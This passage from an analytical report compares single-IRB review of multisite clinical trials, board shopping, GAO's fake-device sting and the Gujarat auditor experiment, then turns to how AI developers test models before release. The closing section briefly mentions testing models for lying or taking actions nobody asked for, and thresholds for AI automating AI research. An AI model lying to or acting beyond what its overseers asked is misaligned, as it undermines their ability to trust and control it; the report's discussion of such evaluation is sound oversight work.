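The panel rated facts about participants lowest, although many of them could be sent in an email. The panellists said that nobody had settled which facts mattered, no standard tools existed for collecting them, and it was unclear who should read them. Many boards also had too few staff. Better procedures could fix these faults. A widely used form from the period of the interviews by Klitzman and colleagues covered only state law, the age of majority and community or cultural differences, with no question about the site's investigator.

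Sending the information also achieves nothing if the board can ignore it. Geisinger, a health system based in Pennsylvania, generally wants consent forms written at a grade 6 to 8 reading level, a standard that would suit many patients elsewhere too. But Geisinger (2020) warns its researchers that when it hands a review to an outside IRB, that board may refuse changes that go beyond local context. Geisinger's patients may therefore still get the harder form, even though the outside board knows what Geisinger wants.

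### Knowledge that comes from being there

Reviewers also learn things by working in a place. An IRB chair told Klitzman and colleagues about keeping a "turkey" list of investigators, which included the well-meaning but clueless and those who were always looking for shortcuts. The paperwork that a single IRB received contained none of this. Staff at an AI company may similarly learn how a model tends to behave from months of using it, without putting what they learn in a report.

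People rarely write down what they know about an investigator's habits. An investigator who cuts corners may never have broken a rule badly enough for a formal finding, and a colleague who called him careless in writing might have to defend the claim. Some hospitals are also reluctant to share what they know with an outside board. Interviewees in *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* worried that local information, such as an investigator's conflicts of interest, would become public.

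A central board can still learn some of what local people know by telephone. The chair of a commercial board described studies that looked fine on paper until someone at the medical centre rang up and said, "Watch out for this guy!" The caller had to know someone at the board and trust them to be discreet. A board that reviews for hundreds of hospitals will have few such relationships. It can make up for a little of this missing knowledge by asking better questions, such as how many other studies the investigator is running. One board director treated an answer of 20 as a red flag.

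Personal knowledge can also mislead. The Johns Hopkins board that approved the hexamethonium study relied on an investigator it knew to be experienced. Some single-IRB staff in the 2019 interviews saw not knowing investigators as an advantage, because nobody could use a friendship to influence them and they did not have to worry about hurting anyone's feelings. Compared with central boards, local boards probably learn more about investigators who worry them and are more forgiving of those they like.

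Local knowledge that a site can report isn't lost under central review, provided that the board asks for it and acts on the answer. The central board mostly doesn't get the knowledge that comes from being at the site, but the hospital still has it. *Consent Builder* notes that under single-IRB review, sites still check that a study is feasible and that their staff are qualified to run it. A hospital can also refuse to host a study that the central board has approved. An administrator who distrusts an investigator can therefore keep him out of a trial without explaining why to a board in another state.

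Early signs of trouble are harder to deal with because they appear after approval. A nurse may notice that participants come back from the second visit confused, or that the investigator has started sending a junior colleague to get their consent. These problems may not be serious enough to require a formal report. If the board's office is down the corridor, she may mention them to someone she knows there. When the board is in another state, the hospital needs someone whose job is to listen to her and pass on what she says.

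## How single-committee review of multisite studies works and what it changed

When a US hospital joins a federally funded multisite study, the board that reviews the study is now usually in another state. That board decides whether the study can go ahead at every US site, and each hospital keeps its other responsibilities for the study. Much of the trouble since the change has come from separating the board's responsibilities from the hospitals'.

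### Who has to use a single board

NIH was the first to act. It proposed a single-IRB policy in December 2014 and finalized it in June 2016. The policy took effect on January 25, 2018, and covers the US sites of multisite studies that NIH funds. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), a proposed regulation that recounts this history, notes that some commenters, mainly universities and their associations, did not want single review to be a condition of funding and stressed the importance of local boards.

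From January 20, 2020, the revised Common Rule extended the requirement to research that other federal agencies conduct or fund. The requirement does not apply if the law, including tribal law, mandates more than one review, or if the agency conducting or funding the research decides and documents that a single IRB does not suit the context. A hospital may still run its own review, but that review no longer counts towards compliance with the Common Rule. In November 2019, HHS announced that many studies already under way could keep using multiple IRBs, after the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and other university groups had objected to switching them.

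FDA has allowed institutions to share reviews voluntarily since 1981 and encouraged it in 2006, but uptake was poor. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards*, the economic analysis that accompanies the proposed regulation, attributes this to a market failure. The board that reviews for everybody bears most of the cost of setting up the arrangement, while the boards that rely on it get most of the savings, so each has a reason to wait for another to volunteer. This fits the trial at 18 children's hospitals, none of which would act as the single IRB. A legal requirement forces somebody to take on that role, but FDA concedes that it would not necessarily change the incentives, which could limit the savings.

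Federal law required a local committee to review medical device trials until the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Harvard Medical School essay's claim that regulations required a review at each site is therefore closer to the truth for devices than for drugs.

The same Act told HHS to bring FDA's rules and the Common Rule into line as far as practicable. The difference matters because companies run or pay for most of the trials that FDA regulates, and the Common Rule does not generally apply to a company's trial without federal support. In September 2022, FDA proposed that every US institution in a multisite trial under its authority should rely on one board, unless:

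- a law requires more than one review
- the trial tests a highly specialised product that needs expertise found only at particular sites
- the trial studies a drug already on the market and is exempt from the usual application to FDA
- the trial studies a device and poses little enough risk for FDA's lighter requirements, or for an exemption from them

The exception for specialised products allows for local expertise. FDA had in mind a product that only a few specialists in scattered places know how to use. The boards at those places understand the product, but none can act for all the others. FDA expected such cases to be rare. It saw less to gain from an earlier start for studies of marketed drugs and lower-risk devices, because most of these studies are not meant to bring new products to patients.

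FDA also asked whether it should exempt studies of communities that a single board could not learn enough about. An advisory committee to HHS had given the example of a study that treats pregnant women at one hospital and follows their newborns at another. An obstetric board and a paediatric board might then each review the part it understood. The committee had also suggested considering an exemption for studies with five or fewer sites.

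FDA does not appear to have issued a final rule in the four years since, so a company running a trial at twenty hospitals can still send it to twenty boards. On June 22, 2026, HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to bring early clinical research back to the United States from abroad. Its roadmap, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), says only that FDA "is considering rulemaking" on a single IRB. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, lists this as a potential future rule, and BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) adds that the formal process can take more than a year. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), a list kept by an association of public universities, includes another rule that HHS plans to propose, on exemptions and IRB oversight, but that rule's title does not mention single review.

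A single-IRB rule would do little for TrialBlazer's main target, the first tests of new drugs in people, because many of these take place at one or a few hospitals. HHS attributes delays in single-site trials to a different cause: some boards won't review a protocol until the company's application to FDA has taken effect. FDA has since opened a pilot scheme in which outside institutions help companies prepare these applications. Under the original proposal, as Ropes & Gray describe it, the institutions would also help start the ethics review at the same time. Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* puts the deadline for joining at October 30, 2026 and the expected number of companies at eight to ten.

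### One trial at twenty hospitals

The most detailed account of what happens when NIH funds a study like the twenty-hospital drug trial comes from the Trial Innovation Network, an NIH-funded programme with single IRBs at Johns Hopkins, the University of Utah and Vanderbilt. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that these boards had supported over 70 studies through more than 800 reliance arrangements. Johnson and colleagues all work at the three universities, so they know the procedure well and have some reason to favour it, though they are frank about its faults.

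The hospital leading the trial proposes a board and NIH accepts it, or NIH names one itself. The research team has to plan for the review before it has funding, because the grant application should include the board's fees. Boards commonly charge for the initial and continuing reviews, and again for each site.

The other nineteen hospitals must then agree to rely on the board. FDA estimates that a reliance agreement takes 15 hours to complete, so nineteen separate agreements would take 285 hours. At the pay rate that FDA uses for an IRB administrator, 15 hours cost about $1,600, roughly as much as a one-hour meeting of a typical board with its chair and staff. An agreement written for one study therefore saves money only if the hospital's own review of the protocol, including the members' reading time, would have cost more. An institution can instead join SMART IRB, a national reliance agreement,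 once and use it for many studies. The Network uses it whenever possible.

Either the board or the hospital can do some jobs, such as checking that the study complies with federal health privacy law. The Network's boards and hospitals use IREx, an online platform run by Vanderbilt, to record who will do what.

This stage can stall in several ways. A private practice or community organisation that is new to research must first formally assure the government that it will follow the rules. Some hospitals do not want to commit until the board has reviewed their site, but the board can't meaningfully review a site that hasn't committed or sent any information.

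Each hospital sends its local context through IREx in three parts. The hospital fills in a general profile once and keeps it up to date. This profile covers its state's laws, the population it serves and any wording it requires in consent forms. For each study, its research office answers questions on topics such as conflicts of interest, staff training and the hospital's usual treatment. The local investigator then describes anything the site will do differently, such as how it will recruit people.

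Several of the Network's studies compared a new treatment with an accepted one, but hospitals often differed in their usual treatment, and this caused more trouble than the Network had expected. A new drug may look safer than one hospital's usual treatment and riskier than another's. The single IRB therefore had to weigh risks and benefits separately for different sites and approve different descriptions of the risks in their consent forms. The protocols generally did not mention these differences, so the board often learned of them by chance in conversations with site staff. The Network now adds questions specific to each study.

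The board first reviews the shared protocol along with the lead hospital's application. The Network's yearly median for this step ranged from 56 to 77.5 days over five years. The board then adds the other hospitals as they apply, which took an average of 12 to 14 days each. These later reviews can be quicker because the board has already judged the design and mainly has to consider how the new site differs. The new hospital completes its own checks before it lets the study begin.

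If a side effect appears a year into the trial, the team may stop enrolling patients while it rewrites the protocol. All twenty boards previously had to approve the new version, but under single review one approval covers every site. FDA cites a study of such cases at the National Cancer Institute's central board. After a major amendment had temporarily closed a trial, hospitals that used the central board reopened it in less than 48 hours on average, while hospitals that sent the same amendments to their own boards took 40.5 days. Across twenty hospitals, the difference would add up to about 770 days of lost enrolment.

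This is the clearest measured benefit of single review, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned to the central board, and those that used it may already have been better organised. FDA also does not make clear whether the 48 hours include the central board's own review of the amendment. Amendments are the most favourable case for single review, because the agreements already exist and the board has already collected information about the local context.

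Reports of harm also go to the single board. A large trial can produce many of them, and under the old system twenty boards might read the same reports. FDA argues that this duplication may not make participants safer, and that a single board may be better placed to notice an important finding and act on it. FDA's inspectors also have only one board to visit.

The board still depends on what the hospitals tell it. FDA says institutions hesitated to rely on each other partly because they were unsure which events to report to which board. Johnson and colleagues say the Network's boards have a consistent process for collecting local information at the start of a study, but the quality of that information varies, which delays the opening of sites. The boards also have limited means of collecting information later, when hospital staff may notice the first signs of trouble.

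### What each hospital still does

Even with a single IRB, each hospital still has many responsibilities. The table shows the usual division of work between the IRB and the hospital, though a reliance agreement can move some jobs from one to the other.

| Part of the study | Single IRB | Each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Agrees to review the site | Decides whether to rely on the board, and sends its local context |
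| Risk | Weighs the study's risks and benefits | Checks radiation safety and the pharmacy's arrangements |
| Staff | Considers what the hospital reports about them | Trains them and reviews their conflicts of interest |
| Starting | Approves the site | Works out who pays for each test, then lets the study begin |
| Amendments | Approves them for every site | Puts them into practice |
| Problems | Reviews serious incidents and can suspend approval | Reports incidents and checks that staff follow the protocol |

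Many hospitals had given most of these jobs to their IRB office. When ethics review moved elsewhere, they had to work out which of the office's duties had moved with it. Investigators often did not know that they now had to satisfy two sets of requirements. The same confusion had contributed to early resistance to central boards. Based on the research in *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States*, FDA attributes institutions' fears of losing local context, and of poor or non-compliant reviews, partly to a failure to separate their own duties from the board's.

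For an investigator at one of the nineteen hospitals, single review can therefore mean more work. She used to deal only with her own hospital's office, and now she also deals with an outside board that may not know her. Johnson and colleagues say that many single-IRB offices outside the Network do not have enough staff to support researchers at other institutions. That job falls to the lead research team, which may also be short of staff or may not know how to do it. The Network's own boards spent many hours explaining the basics of single review to researchers and hospital offices, who remained confused about how it works and what it is for.

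Consent form wording also still causes delays. A hospital may want its own phrasing in a form the single board has already drafted, and the site waits while the two negotiate. But the negotiation now involves only that hospital and the board, and the result doesn't have to be sent to the other eighteen sites.

### Whether studies start sooner

Single review removes nineteen ethics reviews from the twenty-hospital trial, but Johnson and colleagues call the belief that this makes it faster "a dominant misconception". The median time between inviting a hospital to rely on a Network board and receiving its application was 147 days in 2018, falling to 95 days by 2021. The board then took about two weeks to approve the site, so nearly nine tenths of the wait came before the board received the application.

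The fall from 147 to 95 days shows that hospitals became better at single review, but not that single review is faster than the local review it replaced, because every study in the series used a single board. Older evidence allows only a rough comparison. In the emergency-department trial that 44 local boards reviewed, the median times to apply and to get approval add up to about 96 days, 38 of them for the approval, compared with about 108 days at the Network in 2021. These totals do not prove that single review is slower, because medians do not add up exactly and the trials may have differed in difficulty and in when timing began. But the board accounted for about 40% of the wait in the older trial and 12% at the Network, so a faster board would no longer save a new site much time.

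The lead hospital does not seem to save time either. Its wait of 56 to 77.5 days is similar to the average of 61 days that boards took to review the Parkinson's disease trial.

In theory, single review should help most with the slowest hospital. Suppose a study has twenty hospitals, and each local board independently has a 90% chance of finishing within three months. The chance that all twenty finish in that time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, compared with 90% for a single board. But each hospital still has to complete its own checks. If each has a 90% chance of doing so within three months, the chance that all twenty are ready is again about 12%. Single review brings forward the last hospital's start only if its ethics board caused the delay.

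Budget and contract negotiations often delay a study site more than ethics review does. HHS estimates that requirements such as IRB approval and contract negotiation can add up to 13 months before a US trial enrols anyone, and it identifies budgets and contracts as the main barriers to opening a site. Agreeing on a budget can take from a couple of weeks to several months. If the two processes run in parallel, a hospital that takes six months to agree on a budget will open at about the same time whether its ethics approval takes two weeks or two months.

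Some duplication has also survived, as it did at many of the 18 children's hospitals. The FDA expects hospitals to duplicate less work as they get used to single review. Experience does seem to help, since Johnson and colleagues found that research teams coped measurably better if they had been through the process before. They argue that a fair test would measure the full time until a site opens, including the hospital's own checks. Timing only the ethics review would make single review look better than it is.

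### What single review costs

FDA's estimates for its proposed rule are the most complete figures on cost, although they are forecasts. Over ten years, at a 7% discount rate, FDA expects the rule to cost $30 million to $134 million a year and save $117 million to $1,016 million, for a net saving of $87 million to $882 million. Its central estimates are $78 million in annual costs and $453 million in annual savings, a net saving of $375 million.

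The highest net estimate is ten times the lowest, so the figures support a saving but leave its size uncertain. They also leave out some costs that FDA could not quantify, including education and training, liability cover, the work of supplying local context and the income that relying boards lose. Supplying local context proved more complex than the Network had expected, so leaving it out probably understates the rule's cost. Nearly all the benefits FDA identifies are savings of time and money. For the most part, it claims that the rule would maintain participants' protection rather than improve it.

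The savings are also limited because hospitals can't close their own boards. FDA cites a 2007 survey in which multisite studies made up 9% to 35% of the reviews at each research site. A hospital that sent all of these elsewhere would still have to review the other 65% to 91% itself. It would save its board members some time but still need an office, a chair and a computer system.

Meanwhile the reviewing boards have spent money on new systems, extra staff and more members. Research teams must pay the fees and may need to hire someone to handle communication between the board and the sites. Johnson and colleagues complain that nobody has properly documented these expenses or compared them with the cost of local review. Until somebody does, FDA's forecast is difficult to check against experience.

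The case for single review is weakest when a study has only two or three sites. Each additional hospital saves one ethics review but needs its own reliance arrangement and local information, and this trade-off per hospital is about the same whatever the study's size. Other work is done only once per study, such as choosing the board, training the lead team and writing questions about usual treatment. The team does that work to avoid one review in a study with two hospitals, but nineteen in a study with twenty. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the federal requirement might start at five sites instead of two. HHS's advisory committee would have considered exempting studies with up to five sites, so the two proposals differ only over studies with exactly five.

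### One decision or a better one

A study can start on time and within budget even after a bad review. Johnson and colleagues say that the single-committee requirement should be judged by how well it protects participants as well as by speed. They call keeping that aim in view arguably the greatest remaining challenge, but they don't provide a measure of protection.

FDA argues that local reviews of a shared protocol are unlikely to add protection beyond a single board's, provided that the board has the right expertise and can evaluate local issues. An official at one children's hospital doubted that the available boards met this condition. The Parkinson's trial gives FDA's argument some support, since the sites' boards made no substantive change to its protocol. But FDA's other evidence is mostly about delay and inconsistency, and reducing these does not show that the remaining board notices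 more dangers. The cancer board's fast amendments are also better evidence about access than about safety, because the trials had stopped enrolling while they waited, so a slow board mainly kept new patients out.

The best argument that single review improves decisions is still Menikoff's, that one board can insist on a correction at every site and can be held responsible if it does not. The Network's experience with usual treatment supports this to some extent. Because the same board dealt with all the hospitals, it could see that they were comparing the new treatment with different usual treatments. Twenty local boards would each have known their own hospital's practice but would have had no reason to compare it with the others'. Still, the board discovered this by accident, and a careful research team could have found it by asking the sites.

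Single review makes decisions more uniform within a study but may make them less uniform within a hospital. When a hospital's own board reviewed everything, it brought the same habits and precedents to similar trials on the same ward. Two such trials may now have different single IRBs, and one might accept consent by telephone while the other refuses it. Patients in neighbouring beds may therefore get less equal treatment, and ward staff have to remember which board's conditions apply to which patient.

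England has also moved from many local opinions to one opinion per study. The 12 committees that split nine to three over the neonatal trial were the kind that give a single opinion for every hospital in a study. Giving each study to one committee therefore does not make different committees agree, at least about an awkward application.

If those 12 committees had each decided for one hospital, the trial would have run at nine. If one of them, picked at random, decides for all the hospitals, the trial has a 75% chance of running at all 12 and a 25% chance of running at none. The average number of hospitals is nine in both cases. Single review removes the differences between hospitals in the trial, but whether the trial runs at all then depends on which committee reviews it. The research team may well prefer single review, since a trial with the same procedures everywhere is easier to run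 and interpret, but parents at the nine hospitals whose committees would have approved the trial may not.

American single IRBs could disagree more than the English committees, because they belong to different universities and companies rather than one national service. They could also disagree less if a few experienced boards come to do most of the reviews. Somebody could settle this fairly cheaply by running a test like the Health Research Authority's on ten boards that regularly act as single IRBs. If they differ as much as the English committees did, a study's prospects depend heavily on which board reviews it, and under the Common Rule the institution leading the study can propose the board.

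## Who employs, pays and chooses the reviewer

An institution that proposes the board for its own study usually wants the study to go ahead. So does a company that picks a commercial board for its drug trial and pays the board's fee. Every reviewer depends on someone for money and goodwill, and moving review out of the hospital changes who that is.

### What each kind of board depends on

Most members of a local board work for an institution that wants the grant. The institution may also own shares in the company sponsoring the study, or its president may have ties to that company. Federal rules bar members with a personal conflict from voting on a study, but GAO notes that they do not require boards to manage the institution's own conflicts. Some boards do so anyway, and four of the five that GAO interviewed at universities, hospitals and similar institutions exclude anyone whose job is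 to bring in research money. The rule on personal conflicts is not always followed either. GAO cites a 2015 survey in which a quarter of the academic board members who reported conflicts had voted on protocols in which they had one.

A commercial board earns its fees from people who want its approval, though it has no grant to protect. The company that runs it may also sell advice on trial design to the same sponsors, and the company's investors may own part of a sponsor. Five of the six commercial boards in GAO's sample keep the company's business staff off the board. Some also forbid members to own shares in the company. These rules make it harder for sales staff to pressure reviewers, but the company still depends on repeat customers.

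A public board does not need a sponsor's fee, but it depends on a ministry that may also fund the research. Until 2000, the US office that oversaw IRBs was part of NIH, which funded many of the studies concerned. HHS then replaced it with OHRP, which is outside NIH but still within HHS. When OHRP criticised the consent forms in the SUPPORT trial and NIH's leaders defended them, both sides answered to the same Secretary. Nothing shows that OHRP suspended its enforcement action for this reason, but an office outside the department would not have raised that suspicion.

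A ministry can also weaken a reviewer by underfunding it. OHRP's budget had been almost flat for eight years when GAO reported in 2023, and in December 2025 HHS said that staff cuts would slow its work on choosing which boards to inspect.

### Board shopping

A sponsor that can choose among boards can favour a lenient one, a practice known as board shopping. It may submit a protocol to a second board after the first refuses, or learn from experience which board asks the fewest questions and go there first. In the second case, there is no refusal for anyone to notice.

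Sponsors who can shop for a board benefit when boards disagree. Three of 12 committees refused the English neonatal trial. If its team could have tried a second committee after a refusal, the chance that both refused would have been 3/12 × 2/11, or less than 5%. The system as a whole would have become more lenient even if every committee kept the same standards.

A sponsor with no wish to avoid scrutiny may still want a quick answer. Two commercial boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards based at institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few for a general comparison, and a commercial board can be faster for good reasons, such as paying its members and meeting every week. But a board that asks fewer questions also finishes sooner, and a sponsor that compares only turnaround times will favor that board.

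### A fictitious device and three boards

GAO's investigators tested how easily a sponsor could get a bad protocol approved. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), congressional testimony by the official in charge, describes how they invented a medical device company and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of FDA's examples of significant risk. The investigators forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, wrote a deliberately vague protocol and sent it to three commercial boards.

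Two of the boards rejected it. One asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and its manager later said she had worried that the device could cause a fatal infection. A member of the other board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read, received one, and approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board did not check this claim in FDA's public database.

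The investigators also set up a fake board, with a website and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a protocol, asking to add a clinic to a trial of invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. OHRP had three employees to process about 600 registrations and applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true.

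The test shows that board shopping could work, but not how often sponsors do it. GAO chose the three boards partly because their initial paperwork was light, so the one-in-three approval rate is weak evidence about commercial boards in general. GAO also didn't test a university board, which might have done no better. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence, but two rejected the protocol after reading it closely, which is some evidence that a commercial board can turn away a paying customer.

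### Two companies and few inspections

Commercial boards now matter much more than they did in 2009. According to GAO, independent boards reviewed 25% of the research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Nearly all of these boards are commercial in the sense used here. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure, because it shut down much research at universities and hospitals. Private equity firms bought boards and merged them, and by 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share, or about 44% of the total.

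Concentration leaves a dissatisfied sponsor with fewer boards to try, but it also makes each large customer worth competing for. A weakness at either company would affect a great many trials. Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that a focus on profit or speed might make boards less attentive to harm. GAO's evidence for this is mainly expert opinion, since it did not compare the decisions of boards with different owners. Senator Warren's office (2023) went further than these experts and said the private equity takeover had worsened conflicts of interest.

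An FDA inspection can find a board that keeps poor records, but it would probably miss one that keeps good records and approves too much. The inspector reads at most three protocols, along with minutes and written procedures, and the most common serious faults were in the minutes and procedures. Inspections are also limited in number. FDA averaged 133 a year from 2010 to 2021, while OHRP averaged about seven, fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees.

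FDA has since looked at how it chooses boards to inspect. GAO reports in its follow-up that independent boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5% of the boards selected for inspection. Only about 2% of all boards are independent, so FDA was not obviously neglecting them relative to their number, but it was giving little attention to the reviews that covered the most research. FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times the current number.

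The lack of quality measures is a bigger obstacle. After GAO's report, HHS consulted experts on how to measure whether boards protect people, but adopted no new method. Without such a method, it is hard to tell whether commercial boards are more lenient than university boards, or whether either kind has got worse.

### The boards' defence

Commercial boards can point to accreditation as an outside check. All the major ones are accredited by AAHRPP, the only active US accreditor in the field, which compares a board's policies with its own standards and sends other professionals to visit. Some of GAO's interviewees called accreditation the hallmark of quality. Others objected that the visitors look at policies and paperwork but do not audit the board's meetings or decisions. FDA and OHRP officials knew of no evidence that accreditation improves review.

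A better defence of boards that charge fees is that one reviewing thousands of studies can afford to lose a single study's fee, while a university board has only one employer and can't replace it. This argument is weaker when the client is a large drug company, which may bring a board dozens of studies and take them all elsewhere.

The boards also have a reputation to lose, and losing it can outweigh any fee. ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identifies the board that approved the fictitious device as Coast IRB of Colorado. Within weeks Coast announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. But it took an undercover investigation to damage Coast's reputation. Before then, Kutz says, it had approved trials for major drug companies and advertised its speed and a "triple check" for quality.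 Customers can easily see how fast a board is, but a risk it missed may never be discovered.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when those under review stop choosing and paying the reviewer, though in pollution control rather than research. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state had safeguards, including a limit of three consecutive years with one auditor and the power to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. The gap suggests that some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

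Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories with the state regulator. About half kept the old system. For the other 233, the team made four changes:

- It assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- It paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- It sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
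- In the second year, it paid the more accurate auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers who repeated the readings found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, whereas few of the engineers' did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory complying with the law.

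The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the factories that had not chosen it. The original arrangement was therefore causing much of the dishonesty, which could be reduced without replacing the auditors with more honest people. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the dirtiest factories improved.

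The team introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings do little good if auditors still get more work by being known as lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tried doubling government inspections at randomly chosen factories, from two a year to four. Their report to one of their funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives only preliminary results. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The FDA might likewise gain less from inspecting more boards than from changing how sponsors choose them.

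### What carries over to research review

Random assignment would also work fairly well for review boards. HHS could keep a list of qualified boards and randomly assign one to each multisite study. That would end board shopping, since sponsors could no longer pick a lenient board or leave a strict one. HHS would have to draw from boards with the right expertise, and there might be only two for a rare childhood disease. Sponsors would also be unable to leave a slow or incompetent board, so someone else would have to monitor the boards for those problems.

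A central pool for paying research review boards would also transfer to AI review. Sponsors would pay a standard fee into the pool, which would pay the board the same amount whatever it decided. Koivula and Tlaie propose something similar for AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), with a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors.

Repeat checks are much harder to transfer. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and show that the first reading was false, but a second board's refusal of a protocol does not show that the first board was wrong to approve it. Checks could still work for facts, such as whether FDA had cleared a device. An agency could also send boards protocols with known faults, as Goldman and Katz did and as GAO did in effect.

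Paying review boards for accuracy would probably do harm, because the payer would have to judge accuracy by agreement with other boards. A board that noticed a danger the others had missed would then be paid less.

The Gujarat auditors also had a simpler conflict than most boards do, because they could measure the pollution and chose to misreport it. Members of a board that approves a risky study may sincerely think the risk is acceptable and not notice that the sponsor's fee has influenced them. Changing who pays could still remove that influence, but the improvement might be smaller than in Gujarat and would be harder to measure.

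### Four choices for any reviewer

These cases differ in who selects the reviewer, who pays, who can dismiss it and who sees its findings. The table shows the usual arrangements.

| Reviewer | Selects | Pays | Can dismiss | Sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own board | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Investigator and hospital |
| Commercial board | Sponsor or lead institution | Sponsor or grant | Sponsor, by going elsewhere next time | Sponsor and the hospitals in the study |
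| Public board | Ministry | Taxpayers | Ministry | Depends on the law |
| Gujarat auditor, old system | Factory | Factory | Factory or regulator | Factory and regulator |
| Gujarat auditor, experiment | Lottery | Central pool | Regulator | Factory and regulator |

Who chooses the reviewer probably matters most, because a reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to please whoever hands it out, even if the money comes from a neutral fund. Payment matters almost as much. The fee has to be independent of the verdict, and it has to be high enough to cover a proper review, or the reviewer will save money by looking less carefully.

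The threat of dismissal can put pressure even on reviewers who are not paid by the case. A hospital that can replace the chair of its board after an unwelcome refusal has much the same hold over the board as a sponsor that can take its next trial elsewhere. A fixed term would protect a chair at a hospital as well as one at a national agency, if the chair could be removed only for stated reasons and by someone with no stake in the studies.

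The audience for the findings is the easiest of the four to change. The factories in Gujarat presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports and act on them. A research board's refusal may reach only the applicants. When GAO's investigators interviewed the two boards that had rejected their device, one representative asked whether another board had approved it. A shared register of refusals, with reasons, would have let the next board see the earlier refusals before it voted. Sponsors could still ask for a second opinion, sometimes rightly, but the second board would know why the first had refused.

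## AI review inside the developer

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly reviews its own products. It employs the people who test its models, decides whether to act on their findings, and chooses how much to publish. Even the Gujarat factories had less control over their auditors, who worked for outside firms and whose reports went to the regulator.

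In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, began letting outside assessors work in their offices. Knowing what the companies do on their own makes it easier to judge what the assessors add.

### How a developer decides to release a model

Each company has a safety framework, its own published rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. If the results worry them, the company adds safeguards, for example by making the model refuse certain requests, and tests the model again. NPR's *This is how evaluators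 test if an AI model is safe* describes this cycle of tests and fixes, which ends when the developer decides whether to release the model.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, whom ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) identifies as Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that summarises the tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low, and keeps a fuller version private.

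Outside testers have traditionally arrived near the end of this process. OpenAI has let them try early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes their work as a supplement to its own evaluations. They often have to work quickly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models on biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days. It reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four days. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

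### Two thresholds for AI that does AI research

Both frameworks cover models that speed up AI research, since a company whose models improve much faster may not have time to make them safe. But the companies set different thresholds.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It is Critical if it can do AI research entirely by itself. One sign of that would be OpenAI producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024, for several months. A High model must have safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

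Anthropic's March 2025 rules called for stronger security if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or sped up AI development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. By August 2026, the company was using a doubling of its pace of progress as a point of comparison. In its public risk report, it acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

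Suppose that a new generation of models took 20 weeks to develop in 2024. A company would reach Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of speed, at 10 weeks, and OpenAI's sign of a Critical model at 4 weeks. The order may be reversed for OpenAI's lower level, High, because a model that only assists researchers could reach it without passing Anthropic's 2025 test of full automation. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's sign uses calendar time and Anthropic relies heavily on scores from a combined index of tests.

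Two competent reviewers who applied these rules to the same model could therefore reach different verdicts. More expertise would not prevent this, because the difference comes from the standards.

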